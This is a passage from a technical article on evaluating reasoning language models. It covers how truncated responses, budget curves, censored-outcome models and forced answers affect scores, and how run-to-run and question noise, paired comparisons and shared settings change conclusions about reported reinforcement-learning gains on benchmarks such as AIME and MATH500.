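#### Which responses to generate again

Generating new responses only where the first one was truncated saves compute, but with sampling it favours short attempts. In the earlier example, B finishes half its attempts at a question and gets 90% of those right. It would get 50% of the longer ones right, for 70% overall.

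Suppose the evaluator keeps the finished attempts and replaces each truncated one with a new response, under a cap high enough for every response to finish. The replacements are a mix of short and long attempts, so 70% of them are right. The final score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, which is 10 points too high. If the evaluator instead keeps the old cap and retries until a response finishes, only short attempts are scored and the score is 90%.

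Rerunning every question at the higher cap avoids this problem. It takes less compute to give the model its truncated output and let it continue, because it then generates only the additional tokens. The result is equivalent to an uninterrupted run if the settings and prompt template stay the same, since the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. However, not every hosting provider accepts a partly written response.

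Li and colleagues retried truncated tasks with limits of 2,048, 3,072 and 6,144 tokens. In the last round, 515 of 577 attempts finished. They did not select answers by correctness, but retrying can still bias the results toward shorter attempts. They note that the scores apply to this staged procedure rather than to a run with a single cap.

#### Switching off reasoning

Another way to get finished answers is to turn off a model's reasoning. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who invented things such as the radio. Two reasoning models often used up their output limit before answering, so the researchers turned off reasoning in both and regenerated their answers. Almost all of the new answers were complete.

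Switching off thinking is a reasonable way to avoid truncation in a study of how the language of a question affects which inventors a model names. In a comparison of ability, it would mean testing a different configuration of the model. On Althoubi's AIME problems, switching off Qwen3-8B's thinking lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points, whereas a 9% truncation rate could have lowered it by at most 9. If long reasoning is too expensive, the evaluator can compare the models with thinking off, but the conclusion should then be about that mode.

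### Scoring one long run at smaller caps

A single run with a high cap also gives the score at every lower cap. For each response, the evaluator needs only its length and whether its final answer was right. Accuracy within a cap of b tokens is

s(b) = (number of responses that are right and at most b tokens long) / (number of questions)

Plotting this against b gives a budget curve, which can rise or stay level but never fall. In the example, B's curve is at 65% at the original cap and reaches 80% at twice that cap, while A's stays at 77%. The curves meet at the length of B's twelfth additional right answer. An evaluator can report that A is more accurate at caps below that length and B at caps above it, which is more useful than naming a winner at one arbitrary cap. Chen used the same method to find that the two tied Nemotron models would differ at a cap of 8,192 tokens.

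The calculation requires almost no compute once the long run exists. It assumes that the model would have written the same text under the lower cap, which is usually reasonable because the cap only stops generation and the model normally isn't told about it. The assumption fails if the prompt mentions the limit, or if the provider adjusts reasoning effort to fit it. A model told that it has 1,000 tokens may write a shorter solution instead of the first 1,000 tokens of a long one.

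A budget curve cannot show what a cap higher than the largest one tested would recover, because the run contains no text beyond that point. If the curve is flat at its right-hand end, the unfinished responses may be loops, or they may be solutions to hard problems that need more room. The bounds still apply there, so the evaluator can show the remaining truncation as a range from s to s + t.

### Treating unfinished responses as censored

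Statisticians call an outcome right-censored when observation stops before it occurs, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still well. A truncated response is similar, because we know only that it would have been longer than the cap. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) builds a model of reasoning on this idea. It treats right and wrong answers as competing risks, meaning that whichever occurs first rules out the other.

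In one example, Qwen3-8B has to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response ended after 1,478 tokens with the right answer, 97. Another made an arithmetic mistake, rejected 97, and ended after 3,032 tokens with 353. A third was still testing whether 43 divides the number when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. In the statistical model, the first response counts as right at 1,478 tokens, the second as wrong at 3,032, and the third as unfinished at 4,096, with no guess about what its answer would have been.

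At each length, the method estimates two rates among the responses still running: the rate at which they end right and the rate at which they end wrong. Here is an invented set of 100 responses with a cap of 2,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Still running at the start | End right | End wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 100 | 36 | 4 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 60 | 18 | 12 |

In the first interval, the rates of right and wrong answers are 36% and 4%. In the second, they are 18/60 = 30% and 12/60 = 20% of the responses still unfinished. The probability of a right answer within 2,000 tokens is therefore 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 54%, and that of a wrong one is 0.04 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 16%. The other 30% of responses remain unfinished.

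Jiang and colleagues fit the rates by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed records most probable. A completed response contributes the probability of still running up to its length, multiplied by the rate at which responses end with the same result at that length. A truncated response contributes only the probability of still running at the cap, so it affects the estimates without counting as right or wrong.

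For a simple set like the one above, the method gives the same answer as counting. It becomes useful when it also uses the question's text, because it can then predict the three probabilities for a new question at any length up to the cap. Jiang and colleagues used such predictions to choose a model and a token budget for each question in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Under assumed prices, this cost 53% less on average than a strong alternative. The share of right answers within the budget was 96.4%, compared with 97.3% for the alternative.

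The method can also combine runs with different caps, provided the cap is unrelated to how a response would have ended. That condition fails if the engine stops responses that look like loops. Such responses are less likely to end correctly than others still running at the same length, so treating them as ordinary censored records would overstate the model's accuracy at higher caps.

The data give no direct information about accuracy beyond the highest cap tested. In the table, 90% of the responses that ended in the first interval were right, compared with 60% in the second. The outcomes of the other 30 responses are unknown. If 60% of them would end right, accuracy would reach 72%. If only 30% would, it would reach 63%, and if all 30 were loops, it would stay at 54%. All three possibilities fit the observed responses equally well. Jiang and colleagues therefore make predictions only up to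 the cap. An evaluator who extends the fitted curves further is assuming how they continue, and should check the result against the worst-case bounds.

### Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

An evaluator can also interrupt the reasoning at a fixed point and ask for an answer immediately. This takes less compute than letting the response finish, and it gives every question an answer. It measures how well a system answers after its reasoning is interrupted, which is different from its accuracy within the cap or its accuracy when allowed to finish. That is the right measure if the intended product works this way.

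Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, collected about 15,400 full reasoning traces from seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They then cut the saved traces at different lengths. Responses that finished within the budget kept their own answer. For the rest, either the original model had to answer from its unfinished reasoning, or a separate model called Jev read the question and the last part of the reasoning and picked an option. Jev scores the options directly and writes no text. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

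| Reasoning budget, tokens | Original model answers | Jev answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 68.0 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| 1,500 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| 4,000 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| 16,000 | 76.8 | 77.0 |

The full runs averaged 76.9%, so the answers forced at 1,500 tokens were about 5 points less accurate overall. The difference was 1 point on the medical questions of MedQA (94.1% against 95.1% for the full runs) and more than 15 points on the hardest questions of GPQA (72.9% against 88.3%). A forced answer is therefore a poor estimate of the finished answer on tests where long reasoning matters.

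A model can also earn much of its forced-answer score from the question alone. The original models got 53.4% right with no reasoning, partly because guesses on a multiple-choice test are often correct. A model that is good at guessing from the question may gain more from forced answers than a model whose reasoning was close to a solution.

The score also depends on which model answers from the reasoning. On the questions cut off at 1,500 tokens, Jev was 8.6 points more accurate than the original models. Giving them all the same text barely changed this advantage. Jev was already better without any reasoning, so the advantage doesn't mean that it was better at interpreting the reasoning. An evaluator who forces answers should have each model answer from its own reasoning, use the same instructions for all of them, and report how many answers were forced.

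Unfinished reasoning might make an answer worse than no reasoning. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each model used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed it only a fraction of that number. At half the usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right when it reasoned step by step and 53% when it had to answer without reasoning. At 30% of the usual length, the scores were 7% and 47%. Su and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted halfway through its reasoning may invent an ending that contradicts what it has written. Not every model showed this effect, and Grok 4.1 still got 83% right when it reasoned with a tenth of its usual tokens.

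These results are weak evidence that partial reasoning misleads models, because the scores do not separate wrong answers from missing ones. If many responses reached the limit before giving an answer, ordinary truncation would explain the low scores. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for an answer after each cut. On average, the original models did better with 500 tokens of reasoning than with none. Partial reasoning could still have hurt on some questions, and the average includes responses that finished within the 500 tokens.

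An evaluator can test whether interrupted reasoning lowers accuracy by taking the questions on which a model was cut off and comparing its forced answers with the answers it gives without any reasoning. If the forced answers are less accurate, using them would penalize whichever model was cut off more often.

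## Do differences between models survive repeated runs under common settings?

Some differences survive, but many of the gains developers have reported for small reasoning models shrink or disappear when someone else runs all the models several times under the same conditions. Judging whether a gap has survived requires knowing how large a gap chance alone would produce, which depends on what varies between tests.

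### Three sources of variation

The questions in a benchmark are a sample, and another 200 questions of the same kind might suit model A better or worse. The responses are a sample too, because a model that solves a question 60% of the time gets it right in some runs and wrong in others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. For a question x drawn at random, they add up to the total variance of a model's score:

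Var(score) = Var_x(E[score | x]) + E_x(Var[score | x])

The first term measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions, and the second measures how much its score on one question varies between runs. Averaging over more runs shrinks only the second term.

The serving stack is a third source of variation. Neither term includes the systematic shifts it causes, so an evaluator can detect them only by changing the stack.

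### A paired comparison on 200 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions once each. Both are right on 96, A alone is right on 24, B alone is right on 12, and both are wrong on 68. A scores 60% and B scores 54%. If we ignore the fact that they answered the same questions, the standard error of the 6-point gap is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 200] = 4.9 points

A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is +1 on 24 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 164. Its standard error is

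√[((24 + 12)/200 − 0.06²) / 200] = 3.0 points

Pairing reduces the error because the models tend to miss the same questions. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.2 to 11.8 points with pairing and −3.7 to 15.7 without it.

Even the paired result is borderline. The models disagree on only 36 questions. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would occur 6.5% of the time. An evaluator could call this weak evidence for A.

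Readers of a published comparison often have only the two models' average scores, which aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error of the difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one run each, this paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. In the example, the single-model standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 3.5 points, which is not far from the actual paired standard error of 3.0 points.

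Comparing many models also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for multiple comparisons and computes paired intervals from the per-question results that evaluation programs save.

### Averaging several runs before pairing

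With K runs per model, the evaluator calculates the shares a_i and b_i of runs in which each model got question i right. The difference d_i = a_i − b_i replaces the +1, 0 or −1 from a single run. The gap between the models is the mean of the d_i, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

In the example, the differences have a variance of 0.176. Suppose 0.050 of that comes from the questions and 0.126 from the runs. The standard error is then √[(0.050 + 0.126/K)/200]:

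| Runs per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1.6 points |

Four runs help a lot, but going beyond 16 gains almost nothing. Further precision has to come from more questions.

A common mistake is to treat 16 runs of 200 questions as 3,200 independent results, which would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.7. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated samples of the same question can be more than three times as large as those that treat every sample as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

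Other evaluators report only the standard deviation of the average scores from K runs. This leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions and is a poor estimate of run-to-run noise when K is small. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of this noise based on the five averages had about 500 times the variance of one based on per-question results.

Wang found that in paired comparisons of models, noise from runs is usually larger than noise from questions, so averaging over runs is often worthwhile. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Reducing the temperature is not a substitute for averaging. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning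 about code, run noise was smaller at T = 0.2 than at T = 0.8, but question noise was larger, so the total stayed about the same.

### How far small benchmarks move

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured several sources of variation on the same nine open-weight reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. Five of the smaller models came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers during training. The benchmarks were AIME'24, MATH500 and the 40 competition problems of AMC'23. The standard settings were a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a cap of 32,768 tokens.

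Across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, the study reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23. Fifteen points is hard to accept as a standard deviation, because even if a coin toss decided whether each of AIME'24's 30 answers was correct, the standard deviation would be only 9.1 points. The figure is more plausible as the difference between a high run and a low one. Either way, a single run on AIME'24 is a poor basis for ranking models that score within a few points of each other, and the study recommends at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

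Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed average accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p over the same range changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, while higher top-p values usually raised accuracy without making scores less stable.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also repeated one configuration on five computing clusters. AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Chance probably explains part of these differences. If each score was an average of ten runs, and individual runs varied with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically be about 4 points apart even on identical hardware.

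Switching between two evaluation programs left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at 26.6% on AIME'24 but changed S1.1-7B's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. Each score is an average of three runs, so the 4.5-point difference could also be due to chance.

Three of the models also ran under a range of output caps. Lower caps reduced accuracy by amounts that depended on the model and the benchmark.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell as responses got longer, especially beyond 10,000 tokens, and truncation only partly explains this. Almost all responses near the 32,000-token limit were wrong, as expected, but accuracy also fell with length among completed responses well below the limit. Excluding truncated responses therefore removes only part of the trend.

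### Which reported gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated released models with settings tuned for each one. They averaged ten runs on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and three on larger benchmarks. In a separate re-evaluation, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 runs with the same output budgets, prompts and scoring program for each model. Both included three models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their AIME'24 scores, in percent, were:

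| Model | Developers' score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |

Open-RS3 ranked first by the developers' scores but last in both re-evaluations. It scored only 1 point above the model it started from, which got 28.7% in the first re-evaluation. DeepScaleR still scored higher than that model, but by less than its developers' score suggested.

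*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* concludes that DeepScaleR was the only one of these descendants with robust, significant gains. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, but their gains did not carry over significantly to AIME'25, and the others showed no significant improvement. We can check this against the published standard deviations. The table gives each model's gain over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in points, with the standard error due to run-to-run variation in brackets:

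| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) | −2.3 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) | +1.0 (2.1) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) | +7.3 (1.8) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) | +4.7 (1.9) |

On these figures, FastCuRL's gains, like DeepScaleR's, are more than twice their run-to-run error on all three tests. The verdict on FastCuRL therefore looks too harsh if run noise is the only concern. A chart in the study compares the trained models' averages with the spread of the original model's single runs. This comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run.

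But these errors don't account for the choice of questions, which matters a lot on tests of 30 or 40 problems. The team released the model outputs, and a paired analysis of them would be a better test than either comparison of averages.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, held up better. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

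This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is a better method than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had already been trained on another model's reasoning traces, so models built on it had less room to improve than OpenThinker did. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement-learning method, raised the MATH500 accuracy of the less heavily trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%.

Repeated tests of a released model also can't show how much its score would change if the developers trained it again. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about comparisons of reward objectives, where random variation between training runs was larger than the differences being studied. Evaluators need several training runs per method to support a claim about a training method, however often they test each resulting model.

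### How test details compare with chance

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of evaluation details that papers often leave out. Its main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on AIME'24, AIME'25 and GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA. Each score averaged 64 runs in vLLM with the publisher's recommended decoding settings.

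| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | Averages of 32 runs were generally within about 1 point of the 64-run average |
| Random seed | Much larger shifts than repeating the standard test |
| How the AIME dataset handles figures | Up to 3.9 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | Less than 2 points |
| Option order and position of the right answer in GPQA | Mostly more than 5 points |
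| One GPU or two (tensor parallelism) | Less than 2 points |

As a control, Sun and colleagues repeated the standard test for each model and benchmark, and the two averages differed by 0 to 1.4 points. One repetition gives only a rough estimate of the noise. For example, the two averages for the 1.5B model on AIME'24 happened to match, which makes almost any other change look larger than chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance.

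The scores from individual runs are a better basis for judging these shifts. On AIME'24, the 1.5B model's 64 scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The difference between two 64-run averages therefore has a standard error of √2 × 5.9/8, or about 1 point. For this model, a shift of less than 2 points from moving the instruction or adding a GPU could easily be chance. The effect of answer position on GPQA is much harder to dismiss as chance, because GPQA is a larger benchmark and its scores vary less between runs.

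The standard test always placed the right answer at option A, where the models scored best. This may partly explain why all four models beat DeepSeek's published GPQA scores by 2.2 to 6.5 points. Researchers who compare models on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options and give every model the same shuffled versions.

In the seed experiment, Sun and colleagues repeated the test 16 times with each of 16 seeds, but the repetitions added little information. For the 1.5B model, the average stopped changing after the first repetition in 37 of 48 cases, because a fixed seed mostly reproduced the same responses. Each set of 16 was therefore close to a single run, and the large differences between seeds are mostly the ordinary variation between single runs.

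That variation can reverse the ranking of two models even when their average scores are far apart. The 7B model averaged 54.4% on AIME'24 and the 1.5B model 31.2%, but the 7B model's worst run scored 36.7%, below the 1.5B model's best run of 43.3%. A developer who compared a small model's best run with a single run of a larger model could claim a surprising win without changing any weights.

### How many runs are enough?

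Sun and colleagues propose choosing the number of runs from the precision required. If single runs have a standard deviation of s points and the average should be within ε points of its long-run value, then

N ≥ (z·s/ε)²

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With s = 5.9 and ε = 1, about 94 runs are needed. Since s is itself an estimate, the evaluator starts with a first batch, calculates N, and adds runs until there are enough. Starting with 64, Sun and colleagues arrived at between 69 and 116 runs for the AIME tests and between 14 and 28 for GPQA.

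Averaging many runs gives a precise score on the particular questions tested, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The 1.5B model averages 31.2%, so its right-or-wrong marks have a total variance of 0.312 × 0.688, or about 0.215. Its standard deviation of 5.9 points across runs of 30 questions implies that run noise contributes 30 × 0.059², or about 0.105. The other 0.11 comes from differences between questions, which gives the score a standard error of √(0.11/30), or about 6 points, however many runs the evaluator averages.

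With 94 runs, run noise falls to about 0.6 points, but the noise from the choice of questions stays at 6 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes the part of that noise they share, but 30 problems are still too few to measure mathematical ability precisely, however many runs are made. Once run noise is well below question noise, another benchmark is a better use of the remaining compute than more runs.

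### How often does the better system win?

Unstable scores can also be described by how often the better system would score higher. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and ten reasoning strategies on six tasks, running each tested combination 30 times. The strategies are procedures built around a model, such as sampling several solutions and taking a vote. All ten used the closed model GPT-4.1 Nano, while the 12 models included open-weight ones such as DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

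On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the second-best in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model outscored the second-best in 88%. Comparing one run of each strategy would therefore put the top two in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

Averaging several runs solves most of this problem. If the difference between two runs follows a normal distribution, a 77% chance of winning means that the true gap is 0.74 standard deviations. Averaging K runs of each strategy divides the standard deviation by √K, so the better strategy would win 93% of the time with four runs and 99% with ten, provided the questions stay the same.

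The study also divides the variance of individual scores among possible causes. For the models, about 73% came from factors such as the benchmark, the model and the question, and 0.6% from the repetition. The 0.6% covers only shifts that affect a whole run, so it does not capture all the variation between runs. If a model gets one question right and another wrong in one run, then the reverse in the next, that change is counted in the unexplained 26.7%. Greedy decoding did not remove the spread between runs, which is consistent with the numerical and batching effects that cause differences at temperature zero.

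### Can common settings handicap a model?

A developer whose gain disappears in a re-evaluation may reasonably object that the common settings suited the other model, since the same temperature or cap can affect two models very differently. This objection is a weak defence of Open-RS3, because Sun and colleagues list the same settings for Open-RS3, DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and the model all three started from (a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a 32K cap). Hochlehnert and colleagues used common settings to measure sensitivity, but tuned the settings for each model before judging whether the gains were real.

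Comparisons can also understate the baseline's performance. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than Qwen or independent evaluators did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. One paper reported 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%.

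A reader of the LessWrong version of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* objected that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that everyone should rerun both models under the same conditions, but said that, as far as they knew, the RL papers they criticized had not released their trained weights. The reader concluded that those papers gave too little evidence for their claims. That is a fairer verdict than calling the claims false, because correcting only one of the two scores doesn't reveal the true gap.

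*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) shows how a common output cap can create or hide a gain. This re-evaluation compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they had started from. Each model answered every question eight times at T = 0.6, with the same prompt and answer checker, under caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Yang also tested each pair at the cap used to train the newer model and at the next larger cap.

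Write f₀ and f₁ for the share of responses that finish before and after training, and r₀ and r₁ for the accuracy of the finished ones. If truncated responses count as wrong, the change in accuracy splits into two parts:

f₁r₁ − f₀r₀ = (f₁ − f₀)·r₁ + f₀·(r₁ − r₀)

The first part is the gain from finishing more often, and the second is the gain from being right more often after finishing. Suppose the original model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 80% and gets 72% right. Accuracy rises from 42% to 57.6%. Finishing accounts for 0.20 × 72, or 14.4 points, and reliability for only 0.60 × 2, or 1.2. (Yang separates out a third part, for problems that only one of the two models can solve, but it never added more than 2.1 points.)

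At the two lowest caps, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes. Results varied more at the training caps. On 300 physics problems, four of the original models often ran out of tokens even at those caps. Their trained versions gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. In the other 16 pairs, the trained versions gained an average of 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability.

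The low reliability gain of the first four is partly a selection effect. The trained models finished harder problems, which lowered their accuracy on finished responses. When Yang kept only problems on which both models finished at least seven of eight responses, the average reliability gain rose from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

A token cap can also put the newer model at a disadvantage. QuestA and two Polaris models, trained to write longer solutions, scored below their original models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at their own training caps. Yang recommends comparing a trained model with its original at or above the training cap, and reporting how often each one finishes. Using a common temperature mattered less. Nine of the developers had reported results at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.4, and when Yang reran eight pairs at the developers' own temperatures, the gains divided in much the same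 way.

An average gain of about 3 points would be almost impossible to detect on AIME'24, where run noise alone gave the gaps a standard error of 2 points or more after ten runs. A result that was not significant there in the earlier re-evaluation is therefore compatible with a small real improvement. Some of Yang's measured gain may come from answer format. In 12 of 40 sampled problems on which the trained model did better, the responses differed only in the form of the answer or how the checker marked it. Open-RS3 shows no such improvement. At its training cap, its physics score changed by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.4.

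### A proposed minimum standard

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check each answer. It has three parts:

- Both models get the same sampling budget under the same decoding settings. The evaluator plots accuracy against the number of attempts per question and reports the mean and uncertainty from at least three seeds.
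- The report includes how often each model gave no answer, its accuracy on the questions that both models attempted, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If another model judges the answers, the evaluator also checks how much the scores change with the judge's prompt.
- The evaluator tests whether the models have memorized the benchmark and includes at least one set of questions that shows no sign of this.

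The first requirement prevents a common unfair comparison, in which the trained model gets several attempts and the original gets one. But three seeds are too few for AIME. With a standard deviation of 5.9 points per run, the difference between two averages of three runs each has a standard error of 4.8 points from run noise alone. Three runs may be enough for MATH500, where *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* often found standard deviations of about 1 point.

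Truncation can also distort accuracy on shared questions. Tu and colleagues count a question as "not attempted" if the program finds no answer, so a response that reaches the cap before giving one counts the same as a refusal. A comparison restricted to questions that both models attempted would then leave out the hard questions that one model could not finish. The standard would work better for reasoning models if it also required reporting the truncation rate and separated truncated responses from refusals.

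Repeated runs can't reveal whether a model has memorized the test questions. If one model has seen them and the other hasn't, the first will keep its lead in every run and under every common setting. Tu and colleagues tested for memorization by showing models the first 80% of each problem and asking them to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right final answer on 58% of MATH-500 problems but on none from AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release.
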